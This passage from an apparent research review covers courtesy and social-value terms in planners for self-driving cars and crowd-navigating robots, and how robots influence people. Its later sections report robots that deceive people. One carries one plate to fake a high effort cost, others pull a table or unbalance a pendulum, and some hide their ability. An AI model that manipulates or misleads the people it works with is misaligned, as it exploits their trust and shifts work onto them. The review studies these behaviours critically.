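Sun and colleagues also asked whether people already drive this way. They took 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle movements recorded by cameras on nearby buildings. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate two cost functions from 100 of these lane changes. The first had terms for speed, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), steering, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the second added the courtesy term. They then used each cost function to plan the remaining 53 lane changes.

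The plans with courtesy were closer to what the real drivers had done, and they left more room for the driver behind. As Sun and colleagues point out, an extra term will usually improve a model's fit to its training data, so the results on the 53 unseen lane changes matter most. Those results are decent evidence that a robot car can predict human lane changes better if its model of drivers includes some courtesy.

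These results are weaker evidence about why people leave room. A driver who merges well ahead of the next car may be considerate, or may be worried about a rear-end collision. The selfish cost function did penalise closeness to other cars, but it treated cars in front and behind the same way. Adding the courtesy term also lowered the weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000, so some of the smoother merging may come from the heavier penalty on jerk. Because the evidence comes from recordings and simulations, it doesn't show whether people on the road with such a car would find it courteous.

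Three of the same researchers later worked on *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which studied 219 pairs of drivers at roundabouts, one entering and the other already inside. They estimated the share of time that courtesy outweighed each driver's other motives. At an American roundabout with stop signs, the share was 49 per cent for entering drivers and 43 per cent for drivers already inside. For entering drivers at roundabouts with yield signs, it was 31 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in Germany.

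Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to traffic rules and culture. The evidence for a cultural difference is weak because it comes from 25 American pairs and 26 German pairs, at a single roundabout in each country. The stop-sign figure is also hard to interpret, because a driver who stops as the sign requires lets the other driver continue undisturbed, and the method counts this as courtesy.

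### Choosing the weight and knowing the person's costs

Sun and colleagues suggest learning λ_c from human drivers, or setting it higher than the learned value, particularly when a car has no passengers. They acknowledge that it is hard to set and warn against simply copying people, because a good description of how people drive may not describe how a car should drive. Copying people also poses a practical difficulty, given the roundabout study, because the value may depend on which junction's drivers the designers copy.

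The weight on the courtesy term determines how the car trades its passengers' time against that of everyone else on the road. The manufacturer sells to the passengers, so it has a reason to keep the weight low. But if the weight is very high, people may learn to exploit a car that always yields, as a game-theoretic analysis described in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) predicts.

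Whatever the weight, the car's courtesy is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person's costs. In the right-turn example with λ_c = 1 and a baseline of 2, going first totals 6 and yielding totals 4, so the car yields. If the car underestimates the person's cost of waiting as 4 instead of 7, going first totals only 3, and the car goes. A cost function learned from drivers who tolerate tight gaps would cause this mistake with a nervous driver. The car also uses this cost function to predict how the person will react, so one error can make it both overconfident that they will brake and wrong about how much they mind.

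Even if the car ranks the person's options perfectly, people's choices show only what they prefer and how consistently. They don't show whether one unit of cost to the driver in the next lane is as bad as one unit to the passenger. The units come from how the researchers set up the model, so a λ_c of 1 may not treat the two people equally, though it appears to.

### Simpler measures of inconvenience on the road

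Some later courtesy terms avoid modelling everything the person cares about. In *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021), a person drives behind a robot car, and the courtesy term adds up

(v_L − v_H)²

over the horizon, where v_L is the speed limit and v_H is the person's speed. The baseline is a driver who wants to go exactly at the limit. This is easy to compute, but it treats someone who prefers to drive more slowly as inconvenienced. It also charges the robot car for slow traffic that it did not cause.

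*Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2024) uses risk instead of delay. Its planner reduces the total risk that the car imposes on other vehicles, while keeping strict safety limits and the original aim of efficient driving. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) models lane changes with a "social impact" penalty, based on how much braking the car is predicted to cause in surrounding vehicles. This penalty directly addresses the cut-in, but it would miss a driver who wanted to change lanes and couldn't because the robot car was in the way, since that driver may never brake.

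The courtesy measure in Wang and colleagues' roundabout study is unusual because it is based on the other driver's behaviour. It compares the probabilities of the driver's possible actions when the robot car is present and when it is absent, and the reward falls as the two sets of probabilities differ more. This comes close to penalising influence itself, since any change in the driver's behaviour lowers the reward, whether or not the driver minds it.

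The same study tested a reward for "confidence", which is high when one response from the other driver is much more likely than the next most likely one. In simulation, a car that maximised only this reward slowed down to block the other car when ahead of it and sped up to chase it when behind. Both moves left the other driver with fewer options, so a planner rewarded for making other drivers predictable can do so by restricting them. The average distance between the cars was 5.74 metres, compared with 8.74 for a selfish car and 10.26 for a courteous one. The encounter also ended soonest with the courteous car, in 4.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.63 for the selfish car and 5.24 for the confident one.

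*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that may be fairer than an empty road or a perfect helper. VehicleArena is a simulated city in which language models drive cars and carry out passengers' requests. For each scene, the researchers compare a run with the tested model driving to one with the simulator's standard driving program controlling the same car. The difference measures how much worse off everyone else is with the model driving than with a competent driver.

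In the scenes with several model-driven cars, fewer surrounding vehicles reached their destinations with each of the nine tested models than with the standard program. Two of the nine had no collisions in any of the benchmark's 112 tasks. One of these, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 11.4 kilometres per hour and reached its own destination in only 9.4 per cent of the scenes with several model-driven cars. A car can evidently avoid collisions and still obstruct other vehicles. Yang and colleagues use the comparison with the standard program to evaluate drivers, but a designer could put the same difference into a car's objective.

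### Robots that walk through crowds

A robot in a crowd has the same problem as a merging car. It can usually get through faster by making people step aside. Planners for crowds rarely estimate each person's full cost function, and many instead use a physical measure of disturbance.

*Navigating the Crowd* (2026) includes "social work" in the robot's cost. The term comes from a model that treats pedestrians as if the people and objects around them exerted forces on them. Social work is the sum of the squares of the forces between the robot and the pedestrians, so one strong push adds more to the cost than several weak ones with the same total. In a made-up example, a push of 2 on one person adds 4 to the cost, while pushes of 1 on two people add 2 in total.

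*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a robot with a reward for respecting people's personal space. The robot kept further away from pedestrians and yielded earlier. The weight on this reward works much like λ_c, and a middle setting gave people more space without slowing the robot too much. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) describes a more deferential robot, which minimises its "social invasiveness", a measure based on the density and movement of the crowd around it. The length of the robot's path has a weight of only 0.0001, so the robot will make long detours to stay out of people's way.

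These measures estimate how much the robot disturbs people, but not how much each party did to avoid a collision. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025) measure this in *Responsibility and Engagement* by predicting, at each moment, how close two walkers will come if both keep their current speed and direction. This prediction is the baseline, much like the carry-on baseline for cars. A head-on course counts as full conflict, and a course on which the walkers just miss each other counts as none. Each walker's responsibility is the share of the conflict that they removed by changing speed or direction.

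In a simulated head-on meeting, a pedestrian who steps around an unresponsive robot has 100 per cent of the responsibility for avoiding the collision. If both react in the same way, each has 50 per cent. Probst and colleagues warn that the score does not show whether the behaviour was acceptable. In one simulation, a robot comes up behind a pedestrian at twice their speed and the pedestrian has to jump aside, so the robot scores zero. If the robot goes around instead, the pedestrian scores zero, but they are not to blame because they could not see the robot coming.

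They suggest that such metrics could become part of a robot's objective. Rewarding responsibility alone would be risky, because a robot could raise its share by steering towards people and then swerving away. Their second metric, engagement, would help detect this, since it measures how much each walker's actions make a conflict worse.

### Being courteous to everyone at once

Sun and colleagues tested courtesy towards one driver at a time, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to be courteous to everyone. When their robot car slows down to merge behind one person, a driver behind the robot car may have to slow down too. The obvious answer is to add up the inconvenience to all road users, and Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, did this for the choice of route through a city. Robot car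 i receives the reward

r_i = −e_i − β · m_i.

Here e_i is car i's own travel time, β corresponds to λ_c, and m_i is the total travel time the car adds for everyone else. To find m_i, the researchers rerun the day's traffic without car i, keeping everyone else's routes the same, and compare travel times. This comparison uses the robot-absent baseline but omits the max, so a car also gets credit if its presence speeds others up.

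The simulation had 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Robot cars then replaced 40 per cent of them and learned for another 10,000 days. With β at zero, the robot cars' trips became 3.7 per cent shorter than before the switch, while the remaining human drivers' trips became 1.7 per cent longer. Setting β to 0.1 reduced the increase for human drivers to 1.1 per cent without lengthening the robot cars' trips.

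The saving across all vehicles rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. That figure varied by about 0.4 percentage points between repetitions, so the benefit to human drivers is the more reliable result. The simulated people kept their old route habits after the robot cars arrived, so the experiment measures how much the robot cars delayed people but not how people would have changed their routes in response.

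Raising β further to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and worsened it for the robot cars by 1.3, and the overall saving fell back to roughly its level with selfish cars. In the French town of Provins, total travel time increased when β reached 1. In theory this should not happen, because at β = 1 a car's reward is minus the total travel time of everyone on the road, including itself, plus an amount that its own route cannot change. Cars that learned perfectly from this reward would choose routes that reduce total travel time. The cars probably learned imperfectly because m_i adds up small changes in hundreds of trips, and random variation in those trips can hide the effect of a car's own choice.

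Calculating m_i for every robot car in Ingolstadt took about 4.1 million extra simulations, so Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the courteous reward only to the cars whose routes affected traffic most. When the most influential 10 per cent of robot cars were courteous, their trips were 0.2 per cent longer than before the switch, while the selfish robot cars' trips were 4.2 per cent shorter. Human drivers' trips were still 1.5 per cent longer. A city or a fleet operator could impose this, but a passenger in one of the courteous cars would save time by switching the courtesy off.

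## Weighing other drivers' interests: social value orientation

The weight on a courtesy term has an older counterpart in social psychology called social value orientation, which is how much a person cares about what others get. Psychologists have measured it for decades, usually by having people choose between options that each set a payout for themselves and one for another person. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) notes that people often depart from narrow self-interest in such choices. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses social value orientation to train merging cars. It credits Griesinger and colleagues with arranging the possible preferences around a ring, so that a single angle describes each person.

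Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied the angle to driving. If r₁ is a driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's, a driver with angle φ maximises

g₁ = cos(φ) · r₁ + sin(φ) · r₂.

| Angle φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | Egoistic |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Prosocial |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Altruistic |
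| −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | Competitive |

A competitive driver will accept a small loss if the other driver loses more. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about half the participants were prosocial and about 40 per cent egoistic, so they expected a model that assumes purely selfish drivers to predict behaviour badly.

### Estimating the angle from motion

A robot car estimates other drivers' angles from how they move. Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward functions from recorded traffic, using inverse reinforcement learning. The planner then predicts what a driver with each candidate angle would do, and gives an angle a higher probability the more closely its prediction matches what the driver did. If a robot car is waiting to turn left and an oncoming driver starts to slow down, an angle of 45 degrees fits better than zero.

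With these estimates, the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium between all the cars. Schwarting and colleagues chose this over leader-follower planning because it is often unclear in traffic who leads. To save computation, they replaced each driver's optimisation problem with the conditions its solution must meet, and solved all the conditions together. This finds an equilibrium near the starting guess, but the other driver may have a different one in mind, which was one of Dragan's objections to the approach.

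In an equilibrium, each plan is the best reply to the other plan, with that other plan held fixed. The robot car therefore doesn't exploit how the driver would react to changes in its plan, unlike the planner of Sadigh and colleagues. But its plan can still depend on the driver giving way, and Sagheb and colleagues count the method among those that influence people.

### What the angle adds to prediction

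Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. The baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Relative to a baseline mean squared position error of 1, the game had an error of 0.947 when it assumed every driver was egoistic, 0.821 when it gave each driver the fixed angle that best suited the encounter, and 0.753 when it updated the angle during the encounter. The paper reports the last result as a 25 per cent improvement. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in distance fell by only about 13 per cent.

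Most of the gain came from the angle, and a good part of that came from letting it change over time. In the merge described in detail, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at two seconds and left too small a gap. By five seconds the driver had dropped back and looked more prosocial, but after the merge they closed the gap and looked egoistic again. A personality doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle probably describes what a driver is doing at the moment better than what they are like. The finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002) calls for the same caution, because anyone whose lane is ending has to take space from another driver.

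*SocialTraj* (2025), which also updates angles during an encounter, gives an example of ambiguous motion. A car going 16 metres per second begins to move into a lane where another car is going 7, then brakes hard. The method treats the braking as a partial shift towards cooperation, but the driver could equally be trying not to hit the slower car. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out more generally that the formula requires every reward to belong either to the driver or to the other party, whereas avoiding a collision benefits both.

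*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that one angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about themselves or others. Because cos(φ) and sin(φ) can never both be small, no angle describes a reckless driver. The paper also argues that drivers can't see where others are trying to go, so they can realistically care only about others' safety and comfort. Similarly, a robot car may know that a driver dislikes hard braking, but not that they need the next exit.

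### Estimating generosity and being generous

The planner estimates the other drivers' angles and separately sets the robot car's own angle. The 25 per cent improvement concerns only the estimates. A car can estimate other drivers' angles accurately even if its own angle gives their interests little weight.

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable for the car's own angle, since prosocial people tend to be fairer and more considerate. They also suggest that the car could become more competitive when merging, or that the user could set the angle. If the user sets it, a passenger in a hurry would have an obvious reason to choose a less prosocial angle.

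In one simulated merge, the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate was vague while the cars were far apart, came close to the true value as the robot car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away after the merge. In a simulated left turn, the robot car waited while two egoistic drivers approached and did not yield, then turned in front of a third, altruistic driver who slowed down. MIT News' *Predicting people's driving personalities* describes this ability to tell the two kinds of driver apart as social awareness, but says the system was not yet robust enough for real roads.

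Waiting for a driver who won't yield is safer, and considerate drivers expect each other to turn when offered a gap. But a selfish car can also use the same estimate to choose whom to delay. In the earlier merge, cutting in delays the driver by 3 seconds, and merging behind delays the robot car by 4. A driver with time to either open or close the gap will open it if 4 · sin(φ) is more than 3 · cos(φ), which means an angle above about 37 degrees. A robot car with an angle of zero will cut in if it estimates the driver's angle at 45 degrees and merge behind if it estimates zero, so it delays the generous driver by 3 seconds and the selfish one not at all.

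The robot car declines the gap only if its own angle φ is above about 53 degrees, where 3 · sin(φ) exceeds 4 · cos(φ). A car that weighs both parties equally still takes the gap, because its own 4 seconds outweigh the driver's 3.

In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) likewise had a merging car track how cooperative each driver seemed. It got stuck less often than cars that used online planning methods. The researchers begin by observing that human drivers "convince others to change their behavior", and their method helps a robot car better judge which drivers it can convince.

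### The right turn again

An angle can replace the courtesy weight in the earlier junction example, where a person wants to turn right in front of the robot car. If the car goes first, its cost is 1 and the person's is 7. If it yields, the costs are 4 and 2. Weighted by the angle, going first costs cos(φ) + 7 · sin(φ) and yielding costs 4 · cos(φ) + 2 · sin(φ). The car yields when

5 · sin(φ) > 3 · cos(φ), that is, when tan(φ) > 0.6,

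or at about 31 degrees. A courteous car with the generous baseline of 2 switches at the same point, λ_c = 0.6. Dividing the weighted cost by cos(φ) shows why, because it leaves the car's own cost plus tan(φ) times the person's. An angle of 45 degrees corresponds to a λ_c of 1.

The two methods give different results when the baseline is less generous. Suppose it is 4, perhaps because an ordinary driver would have made the person wait briefly. Going first then totals 1 + 3λ_c for the courteous car. Yielding still totals 4, because the car gets no credit for leaving the person better off than the baseline. The car therefore yields only when λ_c is above 1, and with a baseline of 7 it never yields. The car that uses an angle has no baseline, so it yields above 31 degrees in every case.

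A robot car with a positive angle also gets credit for favours. For example, a driver might be sitting behind a slow lorry out of habit, when the next lane would suit them better. Courtesy measured against the carry-on baseline gives a robot car no reason to get the driver to change lanes. With a positive angle, the car gains from doing so if its model of the driver's preferences predicts that they would be better off. It therefore has an incentive to influence people for their own good, and it gives them unwanted help when the model is wrong.

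*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* combines the two ideas by multiplying its courtesy term by sin(φ) and the car's own cost by cos(φ). It keeps φ between 0 and 45 degrees, so courtesy never gets more weight than the car's own cost.

### Cars that learn to help someone merge

Other researchers have put the angle into reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway with four robot cars and 20 human drivers, and a further vehicle trying to join from a ramp. Each robot car's reward was

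R = cos(φ) · r_own + sin(φ) · (sin(θ) · R_robots + cos(θ) · R_humans).

The second angle, θ, divides the weight the car gives to others' interests between robot cars and people. The researchers set it to 45 degrees, which splits the weight equally. They measured crashes, failed merges and the average distance vehicles travelled.

When the four robot cars were egoistic, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most runs. When all four were altruistic, it failed in 12.2 per cent of runs. With only one altruistic car, it failed in 74.4 per cent, but the researchers had designed the scene so that no car could open a gap alone. The crash rates were nearly identical to these failure rates, at 12.8 and 74.5 per cent, because a vehicle that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp.

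The robot cars learned to help by controlling the people behind them. One car, called the guide, slowed down to hold back traffic, then changed lanes to leave a space. A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), varied the weight on human drivers' interests. The merge succeeded with both high and low weights. With a high weight, the guide blocked the vehicles behind it until the merging vehicle was safely in. With a low weight, it braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging vehicle.

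Toghi and colleagues raise the objection that a whole group of drivers loses time for the sake of one. They answer that both human drivers and robot cars travelled further on average than when the robot cars were egoistic. That is a real benefit, but many of the egoistic runs ended in a crash, which cut the distances short. The average also doesn't show how the drivers directly behind the guide fared.

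Two details of the reward make this outcome likely. A successful merge earned a bonus that mattered about ten times as much as anything else, so the cars were mostly learning to get one vehicle onto the road. The reward also gave less weight to a human driver's speed the further that driver was from the robot car, so delays further back in the queue had little effect on it. As in the courtesy simulations, where a car backed up to block a third vehicle, concern for one person led the cars to obstruct others.

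Crashes and failed merges were lowest at an angle between 0 degrees (fully selfish) and 90 degrees (fully altruistic). *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) also found that neither extreme was best. At 90 degrees the car gets no reward for its own driving, and Toghi and colleagues had expected that very altruistic cars might fail to learn basic driving.

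These human drivers were all simulated with a rather cautious driver model, and the researchers leave other kinds of driver to future work. A later paper, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), openly aims for robot cars to form alliances and influence human drivers to improve the group's total reward. The designers intend this influence but leave the cars to learn whom to slow down and how.

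### Altruism across a whole town

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) compared six rewards for choosing routes through Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They simulated 1,200 drivers and replaced about a third of them with robot cars. The selfish reward counted only a car's own travel time. The competitive reward counted that time twice and subtracted the human drivers' average, a weighting that corresponds to an angle of about −27 degrees. The altruistic reward counted only the average travel time of all vehicles travelling at about the same time.

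The robot cars shortened their travel times by up to 5 per cent, and they were faster than the human drivers whenever the reward had a separate term for a car's own travel time. This included a "social" reward that weighted a car's own time and everyone's average equally, much like an angle of 45 degrees. The effect on human drivers varied greatly with the reward. Akman and colleagues also found that some rewards were harder to learn from than others. The altruistic reward is probably one of these because, as with a high courtesy weight in route choice, ordinary variation across hundreds of trips can hide the effect of one car's choice.

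The term that Psarou and colleagues later used in Ingolstadt avoids some of this trouble by rerunning the day without the car. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) tested the term earlier in a small network and found that cars learned good routes faster with it. In that network, though, the best routes for everyone were also the best for each car, so nobody had to give anything up.

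The Ingolstadt weights can be read as angles. The weight that worked best, 0.1, is about 6 degrees. At 0.5, or about 27 degrees, traffic as a whole was slower than at 0.1. Even a nearly egoistic angle of 6 degrees matters in this formula because it applies to the total delay of more than a thousand vehicles. In a merge between two cars, the same angle would hardly change what the robot car does.

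*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models queues at a bottleneck, assumes that robot cars have angles from 0 to 90 degrees because people can control them, while human drivers may also be mildly competitive. But if a car's owner can choose its angle, nothing in the method prevents the owner from choosing a negative, competitive one.

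## A robot that carries one plate so that the person carries two

In the driving cases, robot cars influenced people mostly by changing the space around them, but a robot can also influence people through what they believe about it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a person who knows their own objective but must infer the robot's from its actions. If someone asks for two plates and the robot fetches one, the person may conclude that carrying two is hard for it and fetch the other themselves. A robot that predicts this may bring one plate even when it could easily carry two.

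Dragan had already described robots that choose their actions so that people form accurate beliefs about their objectives. In 2017 these robots needed an explicit reward for communicating, and Dragan was trying to get communication to emerge from the robot's ordinary objective. Communication does emerge from Losey and Sadigh's planner, which has no such reward, but what the robot communicates is sometimes false.

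### Four models of the person

Let θ_r stand for the robot's objective and θ_h for the person's. The robot knows both, and the person knows only θ_h. Losey and Sadigh compare four models the robot could use.

The simplest model assumes that the person already knows θ_r. The person and the robot then follow a Nash equilibrium, and the robot never exploits the person's uncertainty because the model contains none. Losey and Sadigh call this robot conservative.

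An optimistic robot assumes that it can teach the person any objective. It picks the false objective that would make the person most useful to it, and plans as if they already believed it, without working out what would convince them.

A fully rational person holds a belief about the robot's objective and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action. They also realise that the robot takes this belief into account. This gives a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given the other's strategy and the person's belief.

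A trusting person updates a belief in the same way, but assumes that the robot is conservative. They take each action as a sign of what the robot's task is worth to it, and never as an attempt to influence them. "Trust" here means only this fixed assumption, whereas some planners model trust as a quantity that changes with experience.

The trusting model is easier to plan with than the rational one. The robot treats the person's belief about the robot as part of the current situation, like the number of plates on the table. It predicts how each of its actions would change that belief, and how the new belief would change what the person does next. The response model g then takes the belief as a second input, which the robot can also control, though indirectly. This differs from Sadigh's car, which was updating its own belief about drivers when it probed them.

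### What one plate suggests

The robot and the person set a table in two steps. In each step, each can carry 0, 1 or 2 plates. The effort of carrying u plates subtracts θ_r·u² points from the robot's score or θ_h·u² from the person's, so carrying two plates subtracts four times as much as carrying one. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. An unlimited penalty stops them from both carrying plates in the same step. In Losey and Sadigh's example, θ_r is 0.2 and θ_h is 0.25.

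Suppose first that a conservative robot is doing the carrying. In each step, its choices are worth

- no plates: 0
- one plate: 1 − θ_r
- two plates: 2 − 4θ_r

Carrying two plates is better than carrying one if θ_r is below 1/3, and carrying one is better than carrying none if θ_r is below 1. A trusting person who sees the robot bring one plate therefore concludes that θ_r is between 1/3 and 1. If they first thought every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their average estimate is now 2/3, more than three times the true value. They expect little more from the robot, so they carry two plates themselves in the second step.

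| Who carries | Plates | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot two, then robot two | 4 | 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot one, then person two | 3 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Person two, then person two | 4 | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |

A conservative robot produces the outcome in the first row. A robot with the trusting model prefers the second, which gives it 0.4 more but leaves the person 2 worse off and the table one plate short. Bringing nothing in the first step would suggest an even higher effort cost, but the robot would then get only 2, because only the person's two plates would reach the table. Carrying one plate is enough to change the person's belief, and it also earns a point.

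The third row shows the optimistic robot's plan. That robot assumes the person already holds the useful belief, whereas a robot with the trusting model has to act to create it.

### Who carries when either of them could

When θ_r and θ_h are both below 1/3, each step has two equilibria, in which either the robot or the person carries two plates and the other carries none. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying. If they assumed instead that the person did, the person would carry all four plates from the start and the robot would have no reason to bluff.

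The rule does not cover the second step of the bluff, when the person believes that θ_r is above 1/3. This step again has two equilibria. In one the person carries two plates, and in the other the robot carries one. With θ_h at exactly 0.25, the person gains 2 − 1 = 1 from carrying and 1 from letting the robot carry, so they are indifferent. If their effort cost were slightly higher, they would do better to wait. The bluff therefore needs both a false belief and a shared habit that whoever can carry more does so.

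Losey and Sadigh assume throughout that both sides follow the same equilibrium. They acknowledge that this is not true in general and that a complete solution has to allow for uncertainty about the other side's strategy.

### When suspicion helps

A fully rational person knows that a robot might bluff, and can work out which robots would. A bluff that succeeds is worth 3 − θ_r to the robot, and carrying everything is worth 4 − 8θ_r. Bluffing pays if

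3 − θ_r > 4 − 8θ_r, that is, if θ_r > 1/7.

So the rational person concludes from a single plate that θ_r is between 1/7 and 1. Robots between 1/7 and 1/3 are bluffing, and the rest bring one plate because carrying two isn't worth it to them. If every value was equally likely beforehand, only 2 in 9 of these one-plate robots are bluffing. The person's average estimate is 4/7, still well above 1/3, so they carry two plates just as the trusting person does, even though they know the robot may be bluffing.

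The result changes if the person starts out confident that effort is only a small burden for the robot. In Losey and Sadigh's second case, the person's prior belief puts most of its weight on low values of θ_r. If that prior falls off exponentially with a mean of 0.1, about 85 per cent of robots that carry one plate are bluffing. A rational person who sees the robot carry one plate then estimates θ_r at 0.22, which is below 1/3, so they would not take over. The robot therefore carries all four plates, and the person gets a reward of 4.

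A trusting person with the same prior cannot explain the single plate as a bluff, so they conclude that this robot is one of the rare ones with a θ_r above 1/3. Their estimate of θ_r rises to 0.43, they carry two plates, and their payoff is 2.

Losey and Sadigh first describe a rational person as always reluctant to carry a plate, but their results show that this depends on the person's prior belief about what the robot can do. Suspicion helped only the person who had good reason to think the robot capable. Someone meeting an unfamiliar robot has less reason to believe this, and might be better protected by knowing how much the robot can carry than by knowing that robots sometimes bluff.

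### Pulling the table the wrong way

In a second example, Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal one metre away in ten seconds. Each was penalised for its own effort and for how far the table was from resting at the goal at the end. The weights on effort averaged 5 for the robot and 1 for the person. The person initially estimated the robot's effort weight at about 0.1, so they expected it to push far more than it would. After each step, they compared the robot's push with what they would expect from a conservative robot, and adjusted their estimate to reduce the difference.

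The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed towards the goal. The robot with the trusting model first pulled the table away from it. This raised the person's estimate of the robot's effort cost, and the person took over most of the work. This robot used more total effort than either of the others, but its overall cost was lower because the table finished closer to the goal. The person's cost was also lower.

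Influence can therefore mislead a person without harming them. By pulling the table away, the robot gave the false impression that it had no interest in the goal, when it and the person had the same cost for missing it. But the person had underestimated the robot's effort cost by a factor of about 50, and the pull moved that estimate in the right direction, whereas the plate robot moved a person's estimate away from the truth.

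The benefit also depended on the person learning from what the robot did. Losey and Sadigh tested simulated people who never changed their estimate, and others who expected the robot to keep doing what it was doing. With them, the trusting model could do worse than both alternatives, because the robot wasted effort moving the table the wrong way. Robots that assumed a faster learner wasted less effort because they planned a shorter pull. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend starting with the assumption of a faster learner when the robot is unsure about the person.

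*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of planning to several agents and more complicated movement. One agent knows its own objective, and the others estimate it from what that agent does. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the informed agent can do strictly better than if everyone knew its objective. The proof starts from a case where the others' estimates are already correct. If a small departure from honest behaviour would change those estimates and lower the informed agent's cost, a planner that minimises this cost will make that departure.

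One of their simulations shows that such a planner informs others selectively. A person and a robot moved a table together, and only the person knew the correct final angle. The table started at about 35 degrees. When the correct angle was about 63 degrees, the planner acting for the person corrected the robot's belief, because a wrong belief would have raised its cost. When the correct angle was about 17 degrees, the planner focused on moving the table, and the robot learned the angle more slowly than it did with a planner that ignored the robot's learning. In both cases, the first planner's cost was lower than the second's.

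A robot can also influence a person's beliefs in order to teach them. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that shapes a person's understanding of how it works so that they get better at operating it remotely. For driving, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* gives the planner an explicit cost term for what a human driver believes about whether the robot car will yield.

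### Ten people and a pendulum

Losey and Sadigh also tested how people respond to a robot that works against the task at first. Ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, three women and seven men, used a keyboard to help balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart, which a virtual robot also pushed. After some practice alone, each person did five trials with a conservative robot, which always pushed to keep the pendulum upright, and five with a robot that started by pushing it off balance. Half of the volunteers worked with the unbalancing robot first.

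People controlled the cart for a significantly larger share of the time with the unbalancing robot (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time (p < 0.05). People therefore did more work and got a worse result, whereas in the table simulation the robot's initial pull improved the outcome for both the person and the robot.

The volunteers also answered questions on a seven-point scale. They agreed more strongly that the conservative robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright (an average of 5.60, against 3.45 for the unbalancing robot). They felt they had adapted more to the unbalancing robot (5.10 against 3.75). But they were about equally sure that they understood what each robot was trying to do (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference).

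Losey and Sadigh are only partly right to take this as evidence that the robot misled people about its objective. The robot's stated objective was both to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved, but the volunteers wanted only the first. Those who thought the robot's objective differed from their own were correct, although they may have been wrong about how it differed.

The study shows that people will take over when a robot makes a task harder, but the researchers wrote the unbalancing strategy by hand, so the study does not show that a planner would discover it. They also included human involvement in the objective, so the extra work people did was intended. The evidence that misleading behaviour can emerge without anyone asking for it comes from the plate example and the table simulation, neither of which involved real people.

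The researchers wanted people to do more because patients in rehabilitation can come to rely on a robot's help when they need to practise the movement themselves. A robot that seems less willing to help might therefore be good for the patient. But Andriella and colleagues accept such influence only if it is open and people can refuse it, and the influence is not open if the robot hides how much help it could give.

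### Hiding ability from a teammate

The plate robot gains from hiding its ability because the person does work that the robot would otherwise do. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) shows that a robot can have a reason to hide its ability even when it and the person receive the same reward.

In their main example, a person and a robot arm build a tower of blocks. A "capable" robot can pick up any block, while a "confused" one can pick up only the small blocks. The person does not know which kind they are working with, but can learn from what the robot does. The researchers solve jointly for the best strategies of the person and both kinds of robot. Sometimes the capable robot does best by acting exactly like the confused one, so the person learns nothing about which kind it is. The researchers call such a robot opaque.

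Revealing an ability takes time, and the robot and the person may work against each other while the person is still learning. In simulations, hiding the ability with opaque behaviour was the best choice more often when the task was short or the person learned slowly.

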